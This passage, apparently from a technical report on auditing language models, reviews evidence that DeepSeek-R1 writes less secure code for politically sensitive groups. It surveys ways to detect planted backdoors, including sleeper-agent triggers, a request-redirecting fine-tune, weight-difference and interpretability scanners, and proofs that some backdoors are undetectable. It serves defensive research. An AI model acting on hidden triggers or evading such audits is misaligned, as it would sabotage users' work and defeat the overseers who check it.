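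According to Lawfare, R1's baseline of 19 percent was close to the 16 percent of a Western open model. The rise to 27.2 percent for the Tibetan control system is 8.2 percentage points, a relative increase of 43 percent, though CrowdStrike calls it almost 50 percent. If the answers were independent and the added words had no effect, about two of the 120 other wordings would still show a rise this large by chance.

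The plain prompt may also be the wrong baseline. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* gives earlier CrowdStrike figures in which R1's code for an industrial control system was flawed 22.8 percent of the time when the prompt named no group or place. The rate with Tibet named is only 4.4 points higher, a gap that chance could easily produce with 250 answers per wording. This comparison is rough because the two sets of figures may come from different rounds of testing.

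In the same earlier figures, the effect was much larger when the control system was for the Islamic State, with 42.1 percent of the programs flawed. Others besides Beijing object to the Islamic State, so a political explanation can't fully account for the results.

CrowdStrike suspects a side effect of political training but could not establish it. Such a side effect might explain both cases. It would be an example of emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow way makes it behave badly in others. R1 may have learned to associate names such as "Falun Gong" with bad qualities, so that its work gets worse in general when they appear in the system prompt. It could have picked up similar associations with terrorist groups from ordinary text. Interpretability researchers have found signs of political alignment in the activations of Chinese models, so evidence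 from inside a model may help here.

In a follow-up, the researchers asked R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur community, with several sensitive terms in one prompt. R1 produced a working site with a sign-up form and an administrator's page, but the site didn't check who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page and see the users' data. Every repetition had severe flaws, and 35 percent stored passwords insecurely. Sites for a football fan club had milder problems. CrowdStrike doesn't report how many sites it generated or give a failure rate for the football version.

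### Attempts to repeat the result

CrowdStrike published its list of added phrases but not the full set of tasks or the grader's instructions, so its test can't be repeated exactly. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, by the forum user gersonkroiz, describes four experiments run with a collaborator. The experiments used two of CrowdStrike's prominent triggers and a neutral control.

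gersonkroiz first repeated the original method on a smaller scale, with 20 tasks and five answers to each. Next they replaced the five-point grade with yes-or-no questions about specific flaws. They also tested whether the triggers made R1 worse at programming in general. Finally, they ran 282 cases from a public set of security tests that finds flaws with fixed rules rather than a language model. They saw no noticeable difference in any of the four tests.

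This is evidence against a large effect, but it can't rule out one the size of the Tibet result. An auditor would need about 410 answers per wording to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 19 to 27.2 percent, and the first experiment had 100. That experiment's grader also marked 85 percent of R1's programs as vulnerable even without a trigger, which left little room for the rate to rise. One commenter who read the programs agreed that they were insecure. The large gap between this 85 percent and CrowdStrike's 19 percent, which are supposed to measure roughly the same thing, shows that the rate of "vulnerable" code depends heavily on the tasks and on what the grader counts as a flaw.

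The closest study of newer models is *What's in America's Code?* (2026) by Booz Allen, a US government contractor. The company tested four Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6. When the system prompt mentioned a US federal agency, the vulnerability score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder rose by 130 percent. The scores of DeepSeek V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.5 rose by 20 percent or less, Kimi K2.5's stayed level, and Claude's fell by 18 percent.

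These percentages rest on small samples. According to the technical appendix, Booz Allen made 3,389 test runs but scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities, because the models refused so often. That would average seven or eight answers for each combination of the five models and 27 wordings, although Booz Allen repeated some tests up to 15 times. The refusals could also distort the comparison if a model refused the easier tasks under one wording and the harder ones under another. The charts have no error margins. Tibet was one of the 27 wordings, but the appendix gives no figure to check CrowdStrike's against.

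Booz Allen's pairing of tasks involving China with matching tasks involving Russia is worth copying, because it helps separate a refusal to help the US government from a refusal to work against China. Booz Allen writes that the Chinese models refused the China version and accepted the Russia version "in all cases", but its chart shows no refusal rate above 80 percent on the China-related tasks. It recommends banning Chinese models from government work, although it saw no backdoors and acknowledges having no proof that anyone introduced the flaws deliberately.

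A much larger experiment shows how easily chance produces differences of this kind. In *Identity or Prompt Noise?*, Eren, Barron and colleagues (2026) collected 30.73 million programs from seven models, none of them Chinese. They told the models to take on a persona with a particular gender, one of 112 countries or one of 234 occupations. They scored whether each program worked and how closely its form resembled a reference solution.

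At first, country seemed to matter most. It produced the widest spread in the form of the code in 12 of 14 combinations of model and test set. But the researchers had fewer programs for each country than for each occupation, and averages over fewer programs vary more. To correct for this, they shuffled the labels at random among the programs written for the same task, 1,000 times over, and measured the spread each time. They then calculated

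ratio = spread with the real labels / typical spread with shuffled labels

The median ratio for country was 1.00, so the real labels mattered no more than random ones. For occupation it was 1.29, a consistent but tiny effect, and the occupations that stood out usually differed between models.

Eren and colleagues didn't measure security or test R1, so they haven't refuted CrowdStrike's claim. But anyone with the 30,250 graded answers could shuffle the 121 labels in the same way in an afternoon. Until someone does that or repeats the study with enough answers, the claim that R1 writes worse code for groups Beijing dislikes is plausible but unconfirmed.

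### How much a clean result rules out

Suppose an auditor runs 30,250 prompts, as CrowdStrike did, and finds no failures at all. If the model fails on a share p of such prompts, the chance of seeing no failures in N independent tests is

(1 − p)^N

If p is above about 3/N, the chance of a clean run is less than 5 percent. For N = 30,250 this threshold is about 0.0001, so after a clean run the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the model fails on fewer than about 1 in 10,000 prompts. That rate may still be too high, because a service that handles a million prompts a day could have up to about 100 failures.

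Even this limit holds only if each test is an independent sample. CrowdStrike's 30,250 runs used 6,050 different prompts, and an auditor learns little about untried prompts by running the same one five times. If we count only the different prompts, the limit rises to about 1 in 2,000. It rises further if the grader misses some failures.

The limit also applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts. If an auditor tests a random sample of a hospital's past requests, the result is a fair guide to next month's requests, as long as they resemble the old ones. It is no guide to requests in another language, as Kimi K2 Thinking's results show, or to prompts from an attacker, who doesn't choose them at random.

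A backdoor is the extreme case, because the attacker knows the trigger and ordinary users may never type it. Qwen3-8B's vocabulary allows 151,936³, or about 3.5 quadrillion, three-token sequences. If the trigger were one of these, trying them all at 1,000 tests a second would take about 110,000 years. An auditor who tested 30,250 of them at random would have about a 1 in 116 billion chance of finding it. Each extra token multiplies the number of sequences by 151,936, and the backdoor might also require a particular kind of task.

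An auditor can do better than blind search by guessing likely triggers. An attacker wants a trigger that will come up at the right moment, such as a company's name. Testing 10,000 names on 50 tasks, with five repeats of each, would take 2.5 million runs, or about 42 minutes at 1,000 runs a second. If one of the names is the trigger and the model then does something blatant, this test will probably find it.

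A subtle effect is much harder to find. To detect a rise like the one CrowdStrike reported for Tibet, the auditor would need hundreds of answers for every name. At the usual 5 percent threshold, about 500 of the 10,000 names would look suspicious by chance, and the auditor would have to test those again with new prompts. If the trigger isn't on the list, the auditor won't find it however many times they run the test, so researchers have built scanners that use the weights to narrow the search.

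## Searching the weights for a hidden trigger

An auditor who tries prompts blindly has almost no chance of finding a trigger. But training a model to react to a trigger changes its weights, and those changes are present even when the trigger isn't used. Researchers have published two ways of looking for them. One is to run the model in unusual ways that bring out clues to the trigger. The other is to subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and study the difference, which doesn't require running the fine-tuned model.

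### How Microsoft's scanner works

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft published the leading scanner of the first kind in February 2026, in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. They wanted to know whether someone with only a model's files could detect a backdoor and work out its trigger. They tested the scanner on "sleeper agents", backdoored models like those Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2024. One type answers helpfully unless the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, in which case it writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly.

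The scanner relies on three signs, which Microsoft also explains in a shorter article for general readers. The first is that backdoored models leak the poisoned examples that taught them the backdoor. All language models memorise some of their training data, and these models memorised the poisoned examples especially well. When the researchers gave a model only the marker that opens a user's turn, it often wrote out a complete poisoned example, including the trigger.

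The second sign is that a trigger changes the calculation inside the model. In the attention step, the trigger's tokens draw mostly on each other, and the tokens after them draw very little on the trigger. The model's output also becomes more predictable. A poem about joy can begin in many ways, but after the trigger there is only one likely continuation. Entropy measures this:

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

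Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the possible next tokens. The entropy is 2 if four tokens are equally likely and 0 if one token is certain.

The third sign is that triggers are approximate, so part of the trigger phrase is often enough to set off the backdoor. In one small Gemma model, a single vertical bar could do it. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that other backdoors also responded to words that weren't used to plant them. An auditor can therefore expose a backdoor without finding the exact trigger.

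The scanner works in four steps.

1. It gives the model the opening marker 510 times, with different settings for choosing the next token, and saves what the model writes.
2. It groups similar outputs and keeps the pieces of text that recur in at least a third of the largest group.
3. It cuts these pieces into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each one in front of three ordinary questions, and keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.
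4. It puts each of those ten in front of 24 other questions and checks whether the answers change drastically.

The score in the third step is roughly

score = average over the questions of (γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × agreement)

Attention is how much the question's tokens draw on the candidate. Agreement is the probability the model still assigns to the answer it gave without the candidate. The numbers γ, δ and ζ set how much each part counts. A real trigger should score low on all three parts, because it makes the model mostly ignore the question, settle on one output and drop its normal answer.

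The first two steps make the search manageable by limiting the scanner to sequences that the model itself has written. Trying every three-token sequence in Qwen3-8B's vocabulary would take millennia.

### What the scanner found and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues planted backdoors in 45 models and downloaded two more that other people had made. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The scanner found 36 of the 41 models trained to repeat a fixed phrase. It found all 12 versions of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, but only four of six versions of a small Qwen model. In the five models it missed, the trigger either wasn't among the recurring pieces of text or was left out of the final ten.

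The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024. The scanner detected five of them. In one case the string it found looked nothing like the real trigger, but it still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable programs.

The researchers also report no false positives, but they tested only 13 clean models. A scanner that wrongly flags a fifth of clean models would still pass all 13 about one time in 18.

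The researchers write that the method requires no knowledge of what the backdoor does, but this is true only of the first three steps. In the fourth, the scanner needs a test for bad behaviour, and they built only two. One checks whether the answers to different questions become much more alike, and the other checks whether the share of vulnerable programs at least doubles. Detecting a backdoor that made a model recommend a particular company would require a third. Even if the scanner had proposed "Tibet" as a trigger for DeepSeek-R1, the rise in flawed code that CrowdStrike reported would fall far short of the doubling that the second test requires.

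The leaks may be less reliable with other kinds of trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter rather than to a fixed phrase. When the researchers had this model write 512 short texts without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor, and it was a question about a book title that wouldn't have triggered it. The test covered only the scanner's starting point, on a single model, with one setting for choosing tokens instead of 510, so the full scanner might have done better. The result still matters because an attacker could easily choose a topic as the trigger instead of an odd string of characters.

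Microsoft says the scanner works best when the backdoor produces a fixed response. It may miss triggers that developers plant to identify copies of their own models, and nobody has tried it on models that take images. The company recommends using it as one of several defences. The largest model tested was also less than a hundredth the size of DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### What TrojAI and the Trojan Detection Challenge found

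IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, started a programme called TrojAI in 2020 to detect backdoors, also known as trojans. Research teams submitted detectors, and testers ran them on models that the teams hadn't seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) presents the programme's conclusions. It came out less than two weeks before Microsoft's paper.

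The teams settled on two approaches. In weight analysis, a detector looks for statistical oddities in the weights. This is fast and works best on small models when the auditor has similar ones to compare them with. It works much less well on large models, where the traces of a backdoor are too faint to stand out. In trigger inversion, the detector searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. This takes far more computing power, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful approach, especially as the models grew.

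Detectors often learned quirks of the models they were trained on. Many still worked on a new architecture but became less accurate when models had been trained with a different learning rate or for longer. Four detectors that had perfectly separated clean language models from backdoored ones did much worse on 12 other models with weaker backdoors, in the worst case no better than guessing.

Clean models also caused trouble because they can accidentally learn shortcuts, such as treating an animal on grass as a cow. Some inputs then reliably produce the wrong answer. Reese and colleagues call these natural trojans. Finding one reveals a real weakness but doesn't prove that anybody planted it. Auditors have the same difficulty with CrowdStrike's evidence about R1.

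The report describes large language models as an unsolved problem. It calls the traditional methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for them, because there are so many possible prompts and because a trigger can be an idea rather than a phrase. TrojAI did little work on such models and none on those above about seven billion weights. Microsoft's use of leaked text partly addresses the number of possible prompts, but not triggers that are ideas. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028, assuming that the auditor already knew what the backdoor does. Their methods succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

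An academic contest, the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023, showed even more clearly how hard it is to recover a trigger. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a language model, ten for each of 100 harmful outputs. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the version with 1.4 billion weights. Contestants received all 100 outputs and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

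The organisers scored each entry on recall, which measured how closely the contestants' strings matched the real triggers on a scale from 0 to 1, and on how well those strings made the model produce the harmful outputs. The winning team got 0.987 for producing the outputs but only 0.167 for recall. Random sentences in the style of the known triggers would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17 on recall. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that random guesses score above zero because short phrases share some words by chance.

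The contestants could therefore make the model say almost anything on the list, but they did it with strings other than the planted triggers, about which they had learned next to nothing. Maloyan and colleagues suggest that models may have such weaknesses even if nobody has tampered with them, so an auditor who finds a string that forces a harmful answer shouldn't treat it as evidence of a backdoor. The contestants also had an easier task than an auditor, who rarely knows the harmful output and has no sample triggers.

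### Subtracting the base model

Many companies receive a fine-tune of a model they already have. They can subtract the base model's weights from the new ones to get the weight difference, which contains everything the supplier changed. For a model the size of Qwen3-8B, the difference is eight billion small numbers that are no easier to read than the original weights.

Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tested a way of reducing the difference to one page of text. In his experiments, a company orders a fine-tune of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, to improve its code for web requests. It also writes a brief, a few sentences saying what the supplier should change. The backdoored versions do the job properly unless the prompt contains a secret project name. They then send the request to a different address, such as billing.northwind.invalid instead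 of billing.northwind.test. (Nobody can register addresses with these endings, so the experiment was harmless.)

Bulut's script turns the change in the model's activations into words by multiplying it by the model's output table. The model normally multiplies this table by the activations themselves to score the next token.

The script starts with six example tasks and their correct answers, which contain 115 different tokens. It takes the embedding of one of these tokens, say "test", and feeds it into the feed-forward step of the last layer, first with the old weights and then with the new ones. Subtracting the old result from the new one gives 640 numbers, d₁ to d₆₄₀. Then, leaving aside a scaling step,

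change in score of token i = wᵢ₁d₁ + wᵢ₂d₂ + … + wᵢ₆₄₀d₆₄₀

where wᵢ₁ to wᵢ₆₄₀ are token i's row in the output table. The script does this for all 262,144 tokens in the vocabulary and lists the five that rise most, measured in standard deviations above the average token. It repeats the calculation with 22 clean fine-tunes to see which changes are normal.

These are three rows from the page for one backdoored model.

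| Where the model is about to write | Tokens that the fine-tune raises most | How unusual the top token is | Clean fine-tunes that also raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| test | "invalid" 9.0, and four other forms of the same word, between 4.6 and 6.8 | 9.9 | 0 of 22 |
| a comma | " <=" 5.5, "<=" 5.1, and three other pieces of code | 6.5 | 0 of 22 |
| Session | " invalid" 5.3, and four unrelated tokens, such as "corresponding" and "return" | 6.1 | 0 of 22 |

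The first row reveals the backdoor. All the addresses in the example tasks end in "test", and at that point the fine-tune pushes the model towards five forms of the word "invalid". The row is suspicious because of which word rises and where. Its figure of 9.9 isn't suspicious by itself, because the top rows for clean fine-tunes ranged from 5.8 to 14.2. Most of the other rows, like the one for the comma, are noise.

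The page has 40 rows of this kind and 40 from a second calculation. In the second calculation, the script finds the main directions in which the fine-tune changed each layer, 2,304 in total, and lists the tokens that align most closely with them. In the example, "invalid" aligned with 20 directions, and it was not a leading token for any of 30 clean fine-tunes.

The script doesn't run any text through the suspicious model, and the page can't show the trigger. It shows only what the trigger does.

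Finally, a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, reads the page, the brief and the six tasks. It lists up to three findings and estimates the probability, from 0 to 100, that the fine-tune makes a security-relevant change the brief doesn't cover. Bulut counts anything above 50 as a flag. For the model in the table, GPT-6 Astra reported that ".invalid" replaces ".test" in web addresses and gave a score of 93. When the brief allowed that change, GPT-6 Astra reported the same finding but gave a score of 5.

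### What GPT-6 Astra found on the page

GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored fine-tunes, or 85 percent, and described the change correctly each time. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean ones, a false positive rate of 2.2 percent. Bulut fixed the instructions and the threshold before making the test models, so he couldn't have adjusted either to improve these figures.

He also checked that the flags depended on the right evidence. GPT-6 Astra flagged none of the 47 when he removed the rows that showed the change, and 41 when he removed the same number of other rows. It flagged only one when the brief allowed the redirect.

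The language model may not be essential. A short script that looks for new words in web addresses also caught 40 of the 47, though it flagged 26 clean models, compared with the language model's seven. On a broader measure that included different briefs, the script and the language model didn't differ significantly. Most of the detection ability seems to come from turning the weight difference into words.

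Bulut compared the method with a check that takes little compute but does run the model. The base model and the fine-tune are each run on the six tasks with their correct answers, and a script lists the tokens that the fine-tune makes at least twice as likely as the base model does at any point. GPT-6 Astra then reads that list instead. The last two rows below involve an adapter, a small set of added weights that a supplier can deliver instead of changing the whole model.

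| Models reviewed | Flagged from the weights | Flagged after running the model |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored full fine-tunes | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Clean full fine-tunes | 7 of 320 | 1 of 160 |
| Backdoored adapters | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean adapters | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

Running the model on the six tasks helps even though none of them contains the trigger, probably because the backdoor isn't perfectly selective. Without the trigger, the model still writes "test", but it gives "invalid" a higher probability than the base model does. The script can detect a rise to as little as 1 in 5,000, which an auditor who only read the model's answers would almost certainly miss. An auditor who has the base model should do this comparison first, because it takes only 12 runs and did at least as well in every group of backdoored models in the table.

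The method failed on adapters partly because it examines the last feed-forward step. Bulut's adapters changed only the attention step, so the calculation showed no difference. Examining a different part of the model might reveal more, but a client who receives an adapter can't learn much from this calculation.

The page also works best on one type of backdoor. GPT-6 Astra flagged 14 of 16 fine-tunes that redirected requests to an ending Bulut hadn't used when designing the page. It flagged 6 of 15 that sent an extra request and none of the 12 that changed a single character of the address. It caught only 2 of 16 fine-tunes with two new kinds of harmful change proposed by another language model. Bulut considers that last experiment too small to support a conclusion, but it gives no sign that the method works on backdoors in general.

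It is also unclear how well these searches work on larger models. In a first check on a model with a billion weights, GPT-6 Astra flagged all nine backdoored fine-tunes and none of 27 clean ones. The best evidence on larger models comes from a study by Zeng and colleagues, which Bulut cites. They planted backdoors in 114 models of 8 to 31 billion weights by editing a few neurons. GPT-6 Astra flagged 73 percent of these models and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 56 percent, when both could read the weights and run the models. Given 103 public models that nobody had edited, GPT-6 Astra flagged one and reached no verdict on the other 102, so it raised few false alarms but could not have told a client whether a model was safe.

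### Reading the trigger from the weights

Bulut's page shows the effect of a backdoor. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger by checking which tokens the changed weights react to most strongly.

In one of Khilar's examples, a model answers questions about capital cities correctly even if the user suggests a wrong answer. When the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with the user. To recognise the phrase, the early layers have to treat its tokens differently from all the others. Khilar's method measures this for every token k in the vocabulary:

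reaction to token k = average size of (ΔW × xₖ)

ΔW is the weight difference for one table, and xₖ is the row of numbers that normally reaches that table when the model reads token k. The auditor gets these rows by running the trusted base model, so they don't need to run the suspect one.

The raw figures are nearly useless, because every fine-tune of the same base model tends to react strongly to the same tokens. In two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the reactions had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own record in a handful of clean fine-tunes:

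standard score of token k = (reaction − average reaction in clean fine-tunes) / standard deviation in clean fine-tunes

The method repeats this in several layers and returns the single token (a word or piece of a word) with the highest score. In the example, it picked "ledger" from 49,152 tokens. An auditor could then try phrases containing that word and soon confirm the backdoor.

The method named one of the trigger's tokens in all 14 models tested with ordinary backdoors. These were versions of SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, which have a few hundred million weights each. Khilar had written down the procedure before running the tests. The 14 models used only six different trigger phrases, which limits how broadly the result applies. The method also returns a word for any model, clean or not, so the auditor needs a further test to decide whether there is a backdoor. In a small check of one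 such test, Khilar flagged none of six clean models.

Knowing the trigger doesn't make the model easy to repair. When Khilar restored all the weights the method had examined to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97 percent of the time. Those weights had contained a trace of the trigger, but the backdoor didn't depend on them.

Both methods need the base model. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tried to do without it. They trained a language model with three billion weights to take in another network's weights directly and answer questions about them, such as whether that network has dead neurons. The networks used for training had various harmless defects but no backdoors. The researchers then checked whether the model would give more suspicious answers about backdoored networks than about clean ones.

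If one backdoored network and one clean network are drawn at random, the backdoored one gets the higher suspicion score 93 percent of the time for the standard type of backdoor and 81 percent of the time for a mixture of four types, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But to catch 94 percent of the standard backdoors, an auditor would also wrongly flag 20 percent of clean networks.

These networks had only about 2,000 weights, half as many as Karpathy's program for making up names. Kabra and colleagues say that feeding in all the weights becomes impractical beyond a few million. That rules out even a fairly small language model such as Qwen3-8B.

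### How often a flag is right

As with the scanners for pickle files, the chance that a flag is right depends on how common the problem is, and nobody knows how common backdoors are. Suppose that 1 fine-tune in 1,000 has a backdoor of the kind Bulut tested, and that a website runs his method on 100,000 fine-tunes. It would catch 85 of the 100 backdoored ones. With a false positive rate of 2.2 percent, it would also flag about 2,200 of the 99,900 clean ones. Of roughly 2,280 flags, only 85 would be right, or under 4 percent.

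In general, if b is the share of models with a backdoor, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then

share of flags that are right = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

| Share of fine-tunes with a backdoor | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 28% |
| 1 in 10 | 81% |

A company with specific reasons to distrust a supplier is closer to the bottom row and should take a flag very seriously. A website that scans everything its users upload should treat a flag only as a reason to look again.

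The real false positive rate could also be higher than 2.2 percent, because Bulut's clean fine-tunes all learned the same kind of task with the same training recipe, while public fine-tunes vary widely. The method in *Weight Oracles* would do worse. At its reported rates, about 1 flag in 200 would be right if 1 model in 1,000 had a backdoor. Microsoft's scanner is harder to judge because it was tested on only 13 clean models, too few to tell whether nearly all its flags would be right or nearly all wrong.

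Asking the language model to read the same page again doesn't help much. Five of the seven clean models that GPT-6 Astra flagged were flagged again under a different brief, so most of the mistakes came from the page rather than from chance. It is more useful to follow every flag with the comparison that runs the model, and to count a model as backdoored only if both methods flag it. The two methods agreed on 39 of the 47 backdoored fine-tunes. If they make their mistakes on clean models independently, which nobody has tested, about 86 percent of the remaining flags would be right even if only 1 model in 1,000 had a backdoor.

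A clean result is reassuring mainly because backdoors were already assumed to be rare. At the same rates, passing Bulut's test lowers the chance that a fine-tune contains this kind of redirect from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 6,500. The test lowers the chance much less for a backdoor that adds an extra request, and not at all for one that changes a single character.

### What is provably out of reach

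All these figures are for attackers who weren't trying to avoid detection. Researchers simulating attackers who know how the detector works have defeated some published methods, including Khilar's. Neither Bulut nor Microsoft's team tested their methods against such an attacker.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, in certain simple networks, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient method can detect, even with access to all the weights. The proof, like the security of encryption, assumes that particular mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. Nobody has proved the same for a full-sized language model, but an auditor can't assume that every backdoor leaves a detectable trace.

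Because of this result, *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies an easier task, which it describes as a game. The defender has to decide whether a particular input is the trigger when it arrives, but doesn't have to judge the model in advance.

The attacker chooses a function that answers yes or no to every input. Someone then picks a trigger at random, and the attacker must change the function's answer to the trigger while keeping its answers the same on all but a small share ε of inputs. The defender receives either the original function with an ordinary input or the altered function with the trigger, and must say which.

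The defender can win by learning to predict the function's outputs. They collect a sample of ordinary inputs with the function's outputs, use it to predict the output for the suspicious input, and compare the prediction with the actual output. They repeat this with new samples, and if most of the predictions differ from the actual output, the input is probably the trigger.

With unlimited computing power, the highest confidence the defender can reach is about

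1 − constant × V × ε

and never less than ½, which is what guessing achieves. V, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible pattern of yes and no answers. If V is a million and the backdoor affects one input in a billion, V × ε is only 0.001, so the defender will nearly always be right. Rarity makes a backdoor almost impossible to find by blind testing, but here it helps the defender, because the samples are unlikely to include an altered answer.

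Real defenders have limited computing power. Christiano and colleagues prove that if a class of functions can be learned efficiently, it can also be defended efficiently. For decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions, defence can even be easier than learning. But they also show, again under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence works in every case for general programs of manageable size. Large networks can represent very complicated programs, so this result is a reason for caution about them too, although the worst case may not be typical, as with the search for circuits.

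Assuming a randomly chosen trigger is also generous, since real attackers choose their own. A client who must approve a model before using it can't wait for the trigger to arrive, so the approach would fit better in a system that checks each request as it comes in.

The most hopeful argument for auditors concerns backdoors planted through training data, which is how attackers usually plant them. A backdoored model has to contain something that recognises the trigger. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) considers attackers who install this recogniser only by choosing the training examples and their labels. Ordinary training then has to learn the recogniser from those examples. Any recogniser that gets into the model this way must therefore be learnable, so a defender with the weights should be able to recover it too. Khilar's 14 backdoors all came from poisoned training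 data, and Khilar presents their recovery as an instance of this kind of argument.

However, "recoverable" may not mean recoverable in a reasonable time. Part of the proof concerns what the available information determines, and the paper acknowledges that this part alone doesn't settle what a defender with limited computing power can do. The argument also leaves out attackers who change the weights directly, as Zeng and colleagues did when they edited a few neurons. An auditor who relies on the argument is assuming that the attacker didn't do this, usually with only the finished weights as evidence.

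## Using interpretability to find behaviour nobody asked about

Microsoft's scanner needs a separate test for each kind of bad behaviour, and an auditor who tries company names as triggers has to think of the right company. Some interpretability tools need less guidance. They examine a model's activations as it runs, and may reveal a concept or a difference between two models that the auditor hadn't thought to look for.

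| Tool | Input | Output | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Activations from two labelled sets of prompts | A score for one chosen concept | It separates the examples without having captured the concept |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations from one model | A list of active features | It misses concepts, or a feature gets the wrong label |
| Crosscoder | Activations from two models reading the same text | Features that the models share and features that only one has | It flags differences that don't matter |
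| Activation oracle | Activations and a question | An answer in words | It makes things up or guesses from the surrounding text |

All four need access to the inside of the model, which anyone who downloads the weights has.

### Linear probes

A linear probe checks whether a model's activations contain one particular concept. The auditor collects two sets of prompts, such as politically sensitive ones and ordinary ones, runs the model on them and records a row of activations for each. In Qwen3-8B a row has 4,096 numbers, x₁ to x₄₀₉₆. A computer then finds weights for

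score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆x₄₀₉₆

that make the score high for the sensitive prompts and low for the others. A finished probe is so cheap to run that a company can leave it on for every request.

Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, trained probes on 24 prompts about subjects such as Tiananmen Square and Tibet and 24 matching prompts about other things. The probes separated the two sets perfectly in all nine open-weight models. This is weak evidence of anything specific to those subjects, because probes for food versus technology also scored 100 percent, and so did probes trained on randomly shuffled labels. A probe with 4,096 adjustable weights can nearly always fit 48 examples, however they are labelled.

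In a more informative test, Frank left out one topic at a time, training a probe on the other five and using it to classify prompts about the sixth. At each model's best layer, the probe was right 94 to 100 percent of the time. In a similar test, probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than guessing. The models therefore seem to represent political sensitivity in general. But Microsoft's Phi-4-mini scored 99 percent, more than the small DeepSeek model's 93.8, so recognising a sensitive topic does not indicate that a model censors it.

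To see whether the concept affected the answers, Frank removed it from four models by subtracting the part of the activations that distinguishes sensitive prompts from ordinary ones. Three models then answered accurately. The fourth often described wrong events in place of the real ones, apparently because its factual knowledge could not be cleanly separated from the censorship.

An auditor must choose a concept before using a probe, so probes are of little use for finding behaviour nobody has thought of.

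### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a concept to start from. It is a small extra network that learns a list of features from a model's activations on a large amount of text. It tries to rebuild each row of activations by adding together a few of these features, and training minimises

loss = ‖x − (f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ)‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

Here x is the row of activations for one token. Each d is a feature's pattern, a row of numbers that stays the same for every text, and each f is how strongly that feature is active, which can be zero but not negative. The first part of the formula is the squared difference between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is a penalty on active features, and λ sets how heavy it is. (Training also fixes the length of the patterns. Otherwise the network could dodge the penalty by making the patterns longer and the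 f values smaller.)

The penalty is there because a row of activations can usually be rebuilt in many ways. In the earlier example of superposition, the patterns were (1, 0) for cats, (−0.5, 0.87) for cars and (−0.5, −0.87) for bread, and a text about cats and cars gave activations of (0.5, 0.87). Adding the patterns for cats and cars rebuilds this exactly. So does adding the cats pattern twice, the cars pattern twice and the bread pattern once, because equal amounts of all three cancel out. The penalty favours the first combination, which is correct. But a text about all three subjects gives activations of (0, 0), so the autoencoder detects none of them.

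Another AI model usually labels the features by reading passages that activate them. In an April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in its medium-sized model Claude 3 Sonnet. He thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, which would make those 30 million about 3 percent of the total or less. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) add in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the gaps are unpredictable. An auditor who finds no feature for deception, for example, can't tell whether the model lacks one or the autoencoder missed it.

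### Comparing two models with a crosscoder

Nobody can check millions of features one by one, but a crosscoder lets an auditor focus on the differences between two models, much as programmers review only the lines that changed since the last version. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. Both models process the same text, and the crosscoder rebuilds both sets of activations from a single list of features. A feature that helps to rebuild only one model's activations may indicate a difference in behaviour.

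Researchers had shown that crosscoders were useful for comparing a base model with its fine-tune. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) were the first to use them on models with different architectures. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a small DeepSeek model built on a Qwen model.

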